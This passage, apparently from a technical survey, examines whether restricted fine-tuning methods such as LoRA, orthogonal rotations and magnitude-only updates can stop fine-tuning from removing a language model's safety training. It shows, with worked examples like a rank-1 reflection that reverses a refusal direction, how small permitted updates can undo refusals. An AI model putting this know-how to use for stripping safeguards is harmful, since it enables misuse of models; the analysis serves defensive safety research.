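# Restricting what fine-tuning can express as a safety measure

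## What it means to limit a fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already been through a first, much larger round of training. A company might take a general language model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and fine-tune it on legal contracts, solved mathematics problems or examples of polite refusals. Training changes the numbers inside the model, of which there are usually billions. Many popular fine-tuning methods allow only certain kinds of change to these numbers, such as additions of a very simple form, rotations, or adjustments to a few chosen layers.

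Fine-tuning can also teach a model something dangerous or undo the earlier training that made it refuse harmful requests. The restricted methods might therefore serve as a safety measure. If a method cannot express the dangerous changes, the data someone trains the model on should not matter much. Whether that holds depends on what the permitted changes can do to a model, which takes a little linear algebra to describe precisely.

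### Directions and strengths

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A typical layer multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, a table of numbers, to produce an output y = Wx. These matrices hold most of a model's parameters (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). Each block of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has six of them, four in the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, and two in the feed-forward part that follows. Full fine-tuning changes all six in every block. The update to a matrix, written ΔW, is its values after fine-tuning minus its values before.

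Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are mutually perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, the columns of U are mutually perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂ and so on, and Σ holds a list of non-negative strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values. Written out, the layer computes

Wx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), a study of how later training alters language models, describes each term as a route from an input pattern to an output pattern. The list of strengths σᵢ is the matrix's spectrum.

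Suppose v₁ responds to harmful requests and u₁ makes a refusal more likely, while v₂ responds to ordinary requests and u₂ makes a helpful answer more likely. (Single directions in real models seldom have such clean meanings.) Fine-tuning could weaken refusals by lowering σ₁. It could also swap u₁ and u₂, so that harmful requests lead to helpful answers. This swap would leave σ₁, σ₂ and the rest of the spectrum unchanged.

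### The update classes

An update class is the set of weight changes ΔW that a fine-tuning method can produce. For full fine-tuning, this set includes every possible ΔW. The other methods can each produce only some of these changes.

**Low-rank updates.** Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and trains an added product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB

Here A has r columns and B has r rows, and the rank r is usually small, perhaps 8 or 32. A rank-1 update adds a new route from one input direction to one output direction, and a rank-r update adds r of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA* and set one of the two factors to zero at the start, so that training begins exactly at W. The rank limits how many routes the update adds, but not how strong they are.

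**Rotation-only updates.** An orthogonal matrix R is one that satisfies RᵀR = I. Multiplying by it turns or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. (The literature tends to say "rotation" for both, and so does the usage here.) In a one-sided rotation, the method trains only R:

W′ = RW

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this for image generators in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. They treat each column of W as one neuron, so R rotates all the neurons of a layer together and preserves the angle between every pair. They also describe two narrower variants, one that builds R from small blocks to save parameters and one that keeps R within a fixed distance of the identity matrix, and a wider one that adds a trained scaling factor for each neuron.

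A two-sided rotation acts on the input directions and the output directions separately:

W′ = Q_L W Q_Rᵀ

where both Q matrices are orthogonal. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, prove that this class contains every matrix with the same spectrum as W, and no others. The argument is short. Orthogonal multiplication never changes singular values, so nothing outside the set is reachable. In the other direction, if a matrix Z has the same strengths as W, one can choose Q_L to carry W's output directions onto Z's and Q_R to do the same for the input directions, and the product is then Z. "Rotation on both sides" and "fixed spectrum" are therefore two names for one class.

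Qi and colleagues write an update in the coordinates of the original matrix, as P = UᵀΔWV. They call the diagonal of P reshaping, since it changes the strengths of existing routes, and the off-diagonal part rotation, since it connects input directions to new output directions. (If W is not square, some of the update can also fall outside these coordinates.) This usage agrees with the strict definition for small updates but may not for large ones. For example, replacing W with −W is an orthogonal multiplication and keeps the spectrum, yet it gives P = −2Σ, which is purely diagonal and so counts as reshaping.

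**Magnitude-only updates.** The purest case trains the singular values and nothing else. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SVDiff*, did this for image generators, with

W′ = U diag(max(0, σ + δ)) Vᵀ

where δ is a trained list of shifts. The maximum keeps the strengths from going negative, but it lets them reach zero, so an update of this class can switch a route off.

(IA)³, from *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), multiplies a layer's activations (the intermediate vectors) by a learned vector, entry by entry, which amounts to rescaling rows or columns of a neighbouring matrix. This generally changes the matrix's singular directions as well as its spectrum. "Magnitude" can also mean the length of a column. DoRA, as *MAP* (2025) describes it, normalises each column of W + AB and then multiplies it by a learned length. The learned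 lengths change only magnitude, but the AB term can still change directions.

**Bias-only updates.** Some layers compute y = Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a vector called the bias. *BitFit* (2021) trains only the biases and a final layer for the task, and freezes all other weights. In BERT, an early language model from Google, the biases make up less than 0.1% of the parameters. The method can't be applied directly to every model. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, points out that Meta's LLaMA has no bias terms.

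**Frozen layers and directions.** The simplest version trains some layers and leaves the rest alone. Hu and colleagues include a baseline of this kind, in which only the last two layers of GPT-2 change. A finer version freezes directions. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) uses

W′ = U(Σ + M)Vᵀ

where M is zero except in its top-left k × k block. The update can reweight and recombine the k strongest routes, but it cannot bring in a new direction. A method called LoRA-XS, which trains a small matrix between fixed singular directions, reaches the same set of matrices when its rank equals k.

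Another way to limit an update is to express the weights in a specially chosen basis and freeze individual coefficients. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) record a model's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals and use them to build a new basis for each weight matrix. They then freeze the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and train the others.

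Finally, some methods limit only the size of the update. They let the weights move in any direction but keep them within a distance ε of their old values.

### Counting what is left free

A count for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common size, gives a much better idea of how narrow these classes are than their names do.

| What may change | Free parameters | Share of full fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
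| All weights | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Anything that keeps the spectrum (two-sided rotation) | 16,773,120 | 99.98% |
| One-sided rotation | 8,386,560 | 49.99% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Singular values alone | 4,096 | 0.02% |

A full d × d matrix has d² entries. LoRA at rank r has 2dr, the entries of A and B. This overcounts slightly, because different pairs A and B can give the same product. At rank 1 with d = 4,096, the true dimension is 8,191 rather than 8,192. An orthogonal matrix has d(d−1)/2 free parameters, since its columns must all have length one and be perpendicular to each other. Two orthogonal matrices together have d(d−1) = d² − d, which is d fewer than the full matrix, as expected if fixing the spectrum means fixing d numbers.

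Fixing the spectrum of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix removes 4,096 of almost 17 million dimensions, or about 0.02%, so by this measure it hardly restricts the update. Even a one-sided rotation leaves about 64 times as many free parameters as LoRA at rank 16. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that a small update in a completely random direction would, on average, put only one part in 4,096 of its squared size into changing the singular values of such a matrix. Finding that a fine-tuned model has kept its spectrum is therefore weak evidence that anything restricted its training.

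The number of trained parameters does limit how much new information an update can carry. At 16 bits per number, a rank-1 update to the example matrix holds at most 16 kilobytes. A whole model has hundreds of matrices, so its limit is much higher. Rank-1 LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trains about 3 million numbers, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). These take up about 6 megabytes, enough for the text of several long novels. The paper's own method gets its best-known result with 13 parameters and can train as few as one.

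The count is a much weaker guide to how far an update can redirect what is in the model, because choosing between two behaviours the model already has takes only one bit. In the idealised example above, a magnitude-only update could switch off the refusal route by changing a single number.

### From saving memory to safety

Most of these classes exist because full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory and storage. A common rule of thumb, which Li and colleagues cite, is 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions then takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for separate copies. Han and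 colleagues had a similar aim with SVDiff, whose files are 1.7 megabytes, compared with 3.66 gigabytes for the full image model.

A second motive was to avoid damaging the original model. Han and colleagues wanted to fine-tune on a handful of pictures without overfitting, and Qiu and colleagues chose rotations because these preserve the angles between neurons, which they thought encode much of what a network has learned. Later work extended this aim from preserving a model's general abilities to preserving its safety training. Among the examples that Kim and colleagues list, SafeLoRA projects a finished LoRA update using directions associated with alignment, SaLoRA and GuardSpace confine low-rank updates to subspaces derived from the model's activations, and SN-Tune freezes neurons that it identifies as critical for safety.

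The designers of the older classes counted a restriction as a success when it barely reduced performance. Hu and colleagues present it as an advantage that LoRA roughly recovers the full expressiveness of ordinary fine-tuning as the rank rises. A class selected to exclude as little as possible of what users want might happen to exclude what is harmful, but there is no particular reason to assume so.

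### The safety property

For a restriction to count as a safety measure in the strong sense, something like the following has to be true. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model, C the update class, g a measure of harm and φ the highest acceptable level of harm. Then:

*for every dataset, and for every training procedure whose update Δ stays within C, g(θ₀ + Δ) ≤ φ.*

The harm measure g and the threshold follow *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, which counts an attack as successful when g exceeds a threshold set by the defender. The property holds if no update in the class C is a successful attack. "Every procedure" includes imitating given answers, trial and error against an automatic check, and writing chosen numbers directly into the permitted parameters. Because writing numbers directly can produce any update in C, the property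 doesn't depend on the training method, only on whether the most harmful update in C exceeds the threshold.

The "for every" requirement is demanding, but the property loses most of its value without it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that, in one test, fine-tuning on harmful examples restored harmful behaviour while the weights stayed within a distance of 1 from the safe model. Fine-tuning on ordinary harmless tasks moved the weights by more than 2, so someone who had looked only at those tasks might have thought a limit of 1 was strict.

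The starting point θ₀ also needs to stay fixed. Two successive LoRA updates of rank 16 can add up to one of rank 32, and 256 of them can produce any change to the example matrix. Repeated rotations, by contrast, always stay within the class, because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

Researchers often settle for a weaker requirement. Kim and colleagues require that the loss on a set of safety examples rise by no more than a tolerance ε while the model learns one particular task. *Representation Noising* aims to maximize the number of training steps a successful attack needs, which makes harm harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out. Another common compromise is to average over prompts. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) define a safety gap that compares the probability the model gives to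 the intended safe answers with the best achievable, averaged over a distribution of prompts. A model can have a small average gap and still give very bad answers to a few rare prompts.

The property is also not enough by itself, because a class of updates that allows no change at all satisfies it whenever the original model does. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) therefore adds other conditions to resistance, including stability (the defended model still behaves well on ordinary inputs) and, optionally, trainability (it can still learn harmless tasks at about the usual speed).

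Much depends on what g measures. It could measure a capability, meaning what the model can do when it tries, such as giving correct instructions for making a weapon, or a disposition, meaning what the model tends to do, such as how often it complies when asked for those instructions. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires resistance to both kinds of change, learning "a brand new harmful task" and removing existing safeguards.

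A limit on the information in an update could plausibly bound the first kind of harm, at least when the model would have to learn the necessary knowledge from the training data. It is much harder to see how it would bound the second. If a model already has a dangerous ability but declines to use it, fine-tuning can make the model harmful without adding knowledge, just by bringing the ability out, which researchers call elicitation. Even a perfect bound on new capabilities would not reduce this danger for a sufficiently capable starting model.

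Who chooses the data also matters. In the accident setting, nobody wants a harmful model. A few bad examples may have contaminated the training set, but Chen and colleagues note that safety can degrade even when the data is entirely harmless. Training follows an ordinary procedure and stops when the model has learned the intended task. Here, a restriction that only makes bad outcomes rarer is still worth having, and tests on typical datasets are a reasonable way to judge it.

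In the adversary setting, an attacker searches for the worst update the class allows and can choose any data, learning rate and training time. Typical datasets then tell us little, and the full property is the one that matters. *Representation Noising* assumes a stronger attacker, who holds the weights and so could ignore the class unless somebody else controls the training. An attacker who can only send data to a company's fine-tuning service has to work within the class the company picks.

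## Theorems on what restricted updates can represent

The safety property fails if any update in the allowed class produces a sufficiently harmful model. Theorists usually study which models a class can produce by asking whether any update in it turns a given frozen model into a given target model. Their theorems don't measure harm, but a class that can reach every target of a certain kind can also reach the harmful targets of that kind.

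### Low ranks add up across layers

Suppose that a matrix W should become W̄, and call the difference E = W̄ − W the gap. A rank-R update can cancel the R strongest terms in the singular value decomposition of E. The strongest term left over is then the (R+1)-th, and a classical result, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, shows that no other rank-R update leaves a smaller error. ("Error" here means the most that the leftover matrix can stretch an input of length one.)

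Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, extended this to a stack of L linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them. The frozen model computes W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, the target is a single matrix W̄, and the gap is E = W̄ − W_L ⋯ W₂W₁. If every layer gets its own update of rank at most R, then

smallest possible error = the (RL + 1)-th singular value of E.

No choice of updates does better because the change in the product has rank at most RL. The change is a sum of L terms, one for each layer. The term for layer l has ΔW_l in the middle, the original matrices of the later layers on its left, and the updated matrices of the earlier layers on its right. Multiplying by other matrices can't raise the rank, so each term has rank at most R and the sum has rank at most RL. Updates that achieve the best possible result can be built by splitting the RL strongest terms of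 E into L pieces of rank R, then solving for one ΔW_l at a time by multiplying each piece by the inverses of the matrices around it. Zeng and Lee assume these inverses exist, and randomly drawn matrices meet the assumption with probability 1.

With 32 layers of size 4,096 by 4,096 and a gap of full rank, 4,096, the error reaches zero when 32R ≥ 4,096, so rank 128 per layer is enough. At that rank, the updates hold about 33.6 million numbers in total, twice as many as the target matrix has entries, even though the limit looks strict for a single layer, where the two thin factors hold only 6.25% as many numbers as the matrix itself. At rank 16, the updates can cancel only the 512 strongest terms of the gap, which may or may not make up most of it. If the target is close enough to the frozen model that the gap has rank 512 or less, rank-16 updates can reproduce the target exactly.

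A limit on the rank of each layer's update is therefore a good deal weaker in a deep model than in a shallow one.

### Nonlinear networks and transformers

Unlike a stack of linear layers, real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Zeng and Lee handle this by retraining the biases as well. If the inputs are bounded, a large enough bias keeps every number positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the layers behave like a linear stack. They split the L layers of the frozen network into groups of M and use each group to imitate one layer of a shallower target. The rank needed is the largest rank of the gap between any group and its target layer, divided by M and rounded up. For a randomly drawn frozen network and target of width D, rank D/M is enough with probability 1.

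With a width of 4,096, a frozen network of 32 layers and a target network of 4 layers, each group has 8 layers and the sufficient rank is 512. If the target is as deep as the frozen network, each group has only one layer and the sufficient rank is 4,096, which is no restriction. The theorem is also less surprising than "LoRA can turn a random network into anything" suggests, because at the sufficient rank the update contains about twice as many numbers as the target has parameters, enough to store the whole target.

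For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, Zeng and Lee prove that updates of rank D/2 can turn one model into any other of the same size, where D is the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token). Half the embedding size is enough because attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, and two rank-R updates, one to each matrix, can change that product by rank 2R. Most of the updates are to the attention layers, and the feed-forward layers need only new biases, apart from one matrix in the last block and the output layer.

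The theorems rest on fairly strong assumptions. They assume that all the weight matrices are square and invertible, and that the model has no skip connections (links that add a layer's input to its output), which practically every modern language model has. Rank D/2 is also far higher than the ranks ordinarily used. With an embedding size of 4,096, D/2 is 2,048, and at that rank the two LoRA factors together contain exactly as many numbers as the full matrix.

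These theorems don't show that an update with a rank below the thresholds is safe, so they don't support the claim that a rank-16 update can't make a language model dangerous. Zeng and Lee proved that the thresholds are sufficient for representing the target model, but not that they are necessary for nonlinear networks. In their experiments with small ReLU networks of width 16, ordinary gradient training at low ranks got closer to the target than their construction did. They left the approximation error of transformers below the threshold to future work.

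Zeng and Lee prove one impossibility result for freezing early layers. If the first layer of a randomly drawn ReLU network is frozen and all later layers are trained, then with probability 1 no setting of the later layers makes the network equal to a given one-layer target, however many later layers there are. The frozen layer maps a whole region of inputs to zero, so the network gives the same output for every input in that region, whereas the target does not.

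The same argument applies to any frozen layer that discards information, but such layers probably offer little protection in a capable language model. To refuse harmful requests, the model has to distinguish them from harmless ones, so the frozen layers are likely to pass that distinction on, and fine-tuning can then change how later layers use it.

A more recent result gives lower bounds on error at each rank, which is the kind of theorem a safety argument needs. Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, considers a single attention head, a target update Δ* to its query matrix, and a distribution of inputs from some task. The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the target's attention weights and those of the best rank-r update. It depends on the quantity

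T_r = the sum of the squared singular values of G^½ Δ* C^½ after the first r,

where G summarises the keys that occur in the task and C summarises the queries. Under several assumptions, the best error is at most the smaller of T_r/4 and √(2T_r), and at least a constant times the smaller of T_r and √T_r.

The weighting by G and C matters when judging an update by its spectrum. The strongest direction of an update may have no effect because the task's inputs never activate it, while a much weaker direction changes the attention on nearly every input. Even the weighted rank can overstate the rank needed, because attention's softmax function flattens out when one score is much larger than the rest. Conangla Planes constructs cases where about two-thirds of the apparent rank is enough to match the attention as closely as one likes.

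The lower bound is a weak guarantee. For one plausible setting of its constants, including a smallest attention weight of 0.01, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of about 20,000. The gap is wider for long inputs, which usually have many attention weights below 0.01. The result also does not bound the model's final output, since later layers can amplify or cancel the error.

### Rescaling without new directions

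Magnitude-only updates look much narrower than low-rank ones. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which standardise each activation and then multiply it by a trained scale and add a trained shift. If only these scales and shifts change, a layer computes

σ(ΓWx + β),

where σ is here the nonlinear function, Γ is a diagonal matrix of scales, β is the vector of shifts and W stays frozen. Γ can make each row of W longer or shorter but can't mix the rows.

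*The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that a frozen random network can reproduce any smaller ReLU network when only the scales and shifts in its normalization layers are tuned. If the target has l layers of width d, the frozen network has 2l layers, alternately d² and d wide. With probability 1 over the random weights, some choice of scales and shifts makes the two networks agree exactly on all inputs of norm at most 1.

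Once the shifts have neutralised ReLU, two successive layers multiply the input by W₂ΓW₁, which is a sum of d² fixed random matrices of rank 1, each multiplied by one of the scales in Γ. Matching the d² entries of the target matrix gives d² equations in the d² unknown scales, and much of the proof shows that these equations almost always have a solution. For a target of width 64, the frozen network needs layers of width 4,096.

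Here too, the number of trained parameters is about the same as the number in the target. The restriction is weak because the frozen part is large, and a wide enough random layer already contains directions that can be combined into any small matrix. Giannou and colleagues also show that a deeper network with skip connections can replace a wider one, and that the result still holds when most of the random weights are zero. If the target's matrices have rank r, the width needed falls from d² to dr.

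Experiments had suggested something similar before the theorem. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only the scales and shifts in batch normalisation. A network of 866 layers reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. A 110-layer network reached 69.5% with 8,300 trained parameters, compared with 93.3% when all 1.7 million were trained. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best network's top five guesses included the correct class 32% of the time.

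To test whether the position of these parameters mattered or only their number, Frankle and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen weights instead. Accuracy fell to 56% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on ImageNet. A scale controls a whole feature (one channel of the network's activations), and training switched features off by bringing between a quarter and a half of the scales close to zero. So two update classes with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in what they can do.

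These results come from randomly initialized networks. A pre-trained model's features are far more useful than random ones, so rescaling them should achieve more with fewer changes, although neither paper tests language models.

### Prompts and prefixes

Soft-prompt tuning changes no weights. It places a few trained vectors before the embedded input, where they act like extra words in the prompt but need not correspond to real words. Prefix tuning does the same inside every attention layer. In the notation used so far, the update class for both methods contains only ΔW = 0, and a company worried about misuse might reasonably consider offering nothing else. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the second method, ranks ordinary text prompts as the least expressive option, followed by trained vectors at the input only, then trained vectors in every layer.

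In theory, even prompt tuning can be universal. For any desired accuracy, some transformer can approximate every function of a given smoothness if given the right prompt for each. But the proofs use transformers built for the purpose, and the prompts can be impractically long. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, calculate that one such construction needs a prompt longer than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short input–output pairs.

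Most results for a given transformer, rather than a purpose-built one, are limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes pairs of training examples that a one-layer transformer can't learn with a prompt of any length, because the two examples share a token and the outputs the prompt can produce for that token in the two contexts are too closely linked. Meyer and colleagues remove most of the assumptions behind this result. They also prove that, for transformers of any depth, the number of arbitrary input–output pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length and has an upper limit that holds for prompts of any length.

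The proof is essentially a counting argument. A transformer with bounded inputs has a limit on how fast its output can change as the prompt changes, so prompts that are very close together give nearly the same outputs, and only a finite number of prompts differ enough to matter. That number grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, while the number of distinguishable sets of answers to k questions grows exponentially with k. Once k is large enough compared with the length of the prompt, there are more sets of answers than such prompts, and most sets of answers cannot be produced by any prompt.

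Researchers disagree about why prefixes are limited in practice. Attention computes a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that sum to 1. If o is the output without a prefix, pⱼ is the value vector of the j-th prefix entry, αⱼ is the share of attention it receives and α is the sum of these shares, then the output with the prefix is

(1 − α)o + α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + …

A prefix reduces the total attention on the input but doesn't change the ratio of attention between any two input tokens. Petrov and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a prefix can only add a bias to an attention layer's output and can't change which parts of the input the model attends to.

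Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept this for shallow models but dispute it for deep ones. Their measurements showed that prefixes considerably altered attention patterns in large language models. The two positions are compatible because the formula holds in each layer for given inputs to that layer, but a bias added in the first layer changes the inputs to the second, and therefore the second layer's queries, keys and attention weights. Wang and colleagues think the real problem is a trade-off in α, because a long prefix takes too much attention away from the input, while a long input leaves the prefix with too little attention to have much effect.

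The limit more relevant to safety is on the kinds of task a prompt can make a model perform. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. An ideal predictor infers the bias from the flips it has seen, and a prompt works by supplying evidence in advance. A prompt of six trained vectors was enough to make a network predict optimally for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Changing the weights could do the same for an even mixture of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, but no prompt did, because evidence makes the predictor more certain of one bias and can't leave it split between two.

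The single coin is a clean case of elicitation, because the network could already predict such a coin and the prompt selected that behaviour from the many it had learned. Genewein and colleagues' theory agrees with Petrov and colleagues' finding, which they cite, that prefixes bring out existing skills but do not teach new ones. However, soft prompts also made untrained transformers with random weights predict well, so the vectors must have done more than supply evidence.

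If the division roughly holds, it counts against prompt-only tuning as a safety measure, because a language model has usually already learned how to comply with a harmful request, and a prompt would only have to select that behaviour.

### What rotations preserve

The case for rotation-only fine-tuning began with a geometric quantity called hyperspherical energy. Treat each column wᵢ of a matrix as a neuron, scale it to length one to get ŵᵢ, and add up the inverse distances over all ordered pairs:

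energy = the sum over i ≠ j of 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖.

The energy is high when many neurons point in nearly the same direction and low when they spread out evenly. Qiu and colleagues suspected that a good fine-tuned model should have almost the same energy as the original, and designed their method to keep the energy constant.

A one-sided rotation RW keeps much more than the energy. Since RᵀR = I,

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW.

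Rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged. The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between the columns of W, so the columns keep their lengths and the angles between them, and W keeps its singular values and input directions V. Conversely, any matrix of the same shape with the same inner products between its columns is a rotation of W.

A rotation can preserve the geometry of a weight matrix and still reverse the model's behavior. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let R be a rotation by 180 degrees, which is the matrix −I. Then RW = −W. The columns still have lengths 2 and 1 and still meet at a right angle, the singular values are still 2 and 1, and the energy is still √2. But every output changes sign, so the input (1, 1) now gives (−2, −1) instead of (2, 1). If a positive first output means "refuse" and a negative one means "comply", the rotation reverses every decision.

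A full reversal would wreck a real model, but a reversal can also be limited to one direction. Let u be an output direction of length one that encodes refusal. The reflection I − 2uuᵀ reverses the layer's output along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. The reflection is orthogonal, so all the quantities above stay constant, and preserving them does not prevent this change. The update is −2uuᵀW, which has rank 1, so even the smallest LoRA adapter can express it. Whether real models keep refusal in so few directions is an empirical question.

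Multiplying on only one side imposes one limit. RW keeps the input directions V fixed, so if W maps some input direction to zero, RW does too. With WR, the column space (the set of all outputs the layer can produce) is fixed, because rotating the inputs first can't add to it. (Qiu and colleagues write the layer as Wᵀx, so their rotation acts on the input side and leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged.) For a square matrix of full rank, the column space is the whole output space, so the limit has no effect. It matters more in a layer that expands 4,096 numbers to 16,384, where the outputs span at most a quarter of the available dimensions.

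Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025), in *HOFT*, argue for rotating on both sides because a one-sided rotation keeps the input directions fixed, while a two-sided rotation can produce every matrix with the same singular values. For the one-sided rotation that brings M closest to such a matrix M̂, they bound the remaining error by 2√m times the overall size of M, where m is the number of rows. This bound is very loose because M and M̂ have the same overall size, so even leaving M unchanged gives an error of at most twice that size.

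The two-sided method of Moreno Arcas and colleagues does not in general preserve hyperspherical energy, although they describe it as doing so. They treat "same energy" and "same singular values" as equivalent, but the energy depends on the angles between columns, which a rotation on the input side can change. Rotating the inputs of the earlier matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees leaves the singular values at 2 and 1, but increases the angle between the columns from 90 to about 127 degrees and lowers the energy from 1.41 to 1.12. Conversely, doubling the length of one column changes the singular values but not the energy. So the two-sided class preserves only the singular values and loses the property that originally motivated rotations.

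### Counting what an update can carry

Some limits apply to any architecture. Suppose an update is stored in b bits, and everything else needed to rebuild the fine-tuned model is fixed before anyone sees the training data. There are 2ᵇ strings of b bits, and each gives one model, so fine-tuning can produce at most 2ᵇ different models, regardless of the training algorithm or how long it runs.

An update of b bits can produce at most 2ᵇ different models, which puts a firm bound on how much arbitrary new material a model can memorise. Suppose the data contain the answers to n yes-or-no questions, decided by fair coin flips after the 2ᵇ candidate models are fixed. Each candidate has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of getting all the answers right, so the chance that at least one does is at most 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ. Morris and colleagues trained an update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With 228 questions, the chance that any update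 of that size fits all the answers is below one in a million.

The condition that everything else be fixed is easy to violate by accident. Small updates often use a random projection to turn a few trained numbers into changes to millions of weights. If someone tries 1,024 random seeds and keeps the one that works best on the data, the choice of seed carries another 10 bits. Choosing which layers to adapt in the same way also adds information. The trained numbers must have finite precision as well, because a single real number with unlimited digits could store any amount of data.

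The bound limits the number of reachable models, so it doesn't limit how bad the worst of them is. For example, if a company prepares two versions of a model in advance, one that refuses harmful requests and one that doesn't, a single bit is enough to switch between them.

An ordinary update class might contain the second version even though no sensible defender would include it on purpose. If candidates behaved like independent random draws and one in a million were harmful, a class of 2²³ candidates, about 8.4 million, would almost certainly include at least one harmful candidate. Specifying a member of that class takes 23 bits, fewer than two ordinary 16-bit parameters contain. Real updates are not independent draws and nobody knows the true fraction, so these numbers are only illustrative. Still, a class would have to be tiny for its size alone to rule out a rare kind of model, and a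 larger class would have to be chosen very carefully.

Even when the harm depends on knowledge the model lacks, the bound limits how many bits an update can hold, regardless of their importance. A short missing detail might fit easily into a small update and matter more than a megabyte of background.

### Repeated fine-tuning

The limits so far apply to a single round of fine-tuning. If a user can start each round from the result of the last, as with the successive LoRA updates described earlier, a limit on each round carries over to the total only if the class of permitted updates is closed, meaning that two permitted updates in a row always amount to one permitted update.

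| Allowed in one round | Reachable after k rounds |
|---|---|
| Any rotation, on one side or both | One rotation of the same kind |
| Rotation within fixed blocks | One rotation within the same blocks |
| Rescaling the rows | One rescaling of the rows |
| Changes to certain layers only | Changes to the same layers |
| An update of rank r | An update of rank up to kr |
| Movement by a distance of up to ε | Movement by up to kε |
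| Rotation by an angle of up to φ | Rotation by up to kφ |
| b bits | Up to kb bits |

Each closed class in the first four rows either multiplies by a matrix from a family closed under multiplication or confines changes to a fixed set of weights. Limits on rank, distance or bits apply to each round separately, so several rounds together can exceed the limit for one. Qiu and colleagues' narrower variant, which keeps the rotation close to the identity, replaces a closed class with a per-round limit of this kind. In the two-dimensional example, 180 rounds limited to one degree each are enough to reverse every output.

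Closure can also depend on the implementation. For example, a class of updates that may only recombine the k strongest directions of W is closed if those directions are always taken from the original matrix. But if the software recomputes them before each round, a user can weaken one direction until it drops out of the top k, and the direction that replaces it becomes trainable.

A class can be unsafe even if it is closed, meaning that further rounds of fine-tuning add nothing to it. For example, the rotation class already contains −W after the first round.

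### Existence and training

Most of these theorems show that an update exists but don't show whether training would find it or how many examples that would take. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that Zeng and Lee's result concerns capacity and leaves the number of examples open. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) makes a similar point about the training algorithm, and works out the loss that an idealised, continuous version of gradient descent reaches at each rank.

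A harmful update that ordinary training practically never finds poses little threat when the concern is accidents. Its rarity is less reassuring against an adversary, who can try other algorithms or set the update's parameters directly.

Failed training runs are also poor evidence that an update doesn't exist. Conangla Planes notes that when a low-rank adapter does badly, we can't tell from the result whether it lacked the capacity or was just harder to train. For example, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos trained only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers of two random networks on CIFAR-10, and reached accuracies of 61% and 30% after ten passes through the data. Frankle and colleagues later did the same with networks that had similar numbers of parameters, but trained for the usual hundred or more passes and reached 80% and 70%.

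## Mathematical guarantees that a constrained update keeps a model safe

A safety guarantee has to start from a model that already behaves well and show that every permitted update keeps it that way. Researchers have based such arguments on limiting how far the weights move, on holding certain activations fixed, and on training only in directions that leave a measured safety loss unchanged.

### Keeping the weights close

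Suppose fine-tuning may move the weights θ by at most a distance ε from a safe model θₛ. Let Gₛ be the safety gap described earlier, in units of log-probability. Chen and colleagues prove that

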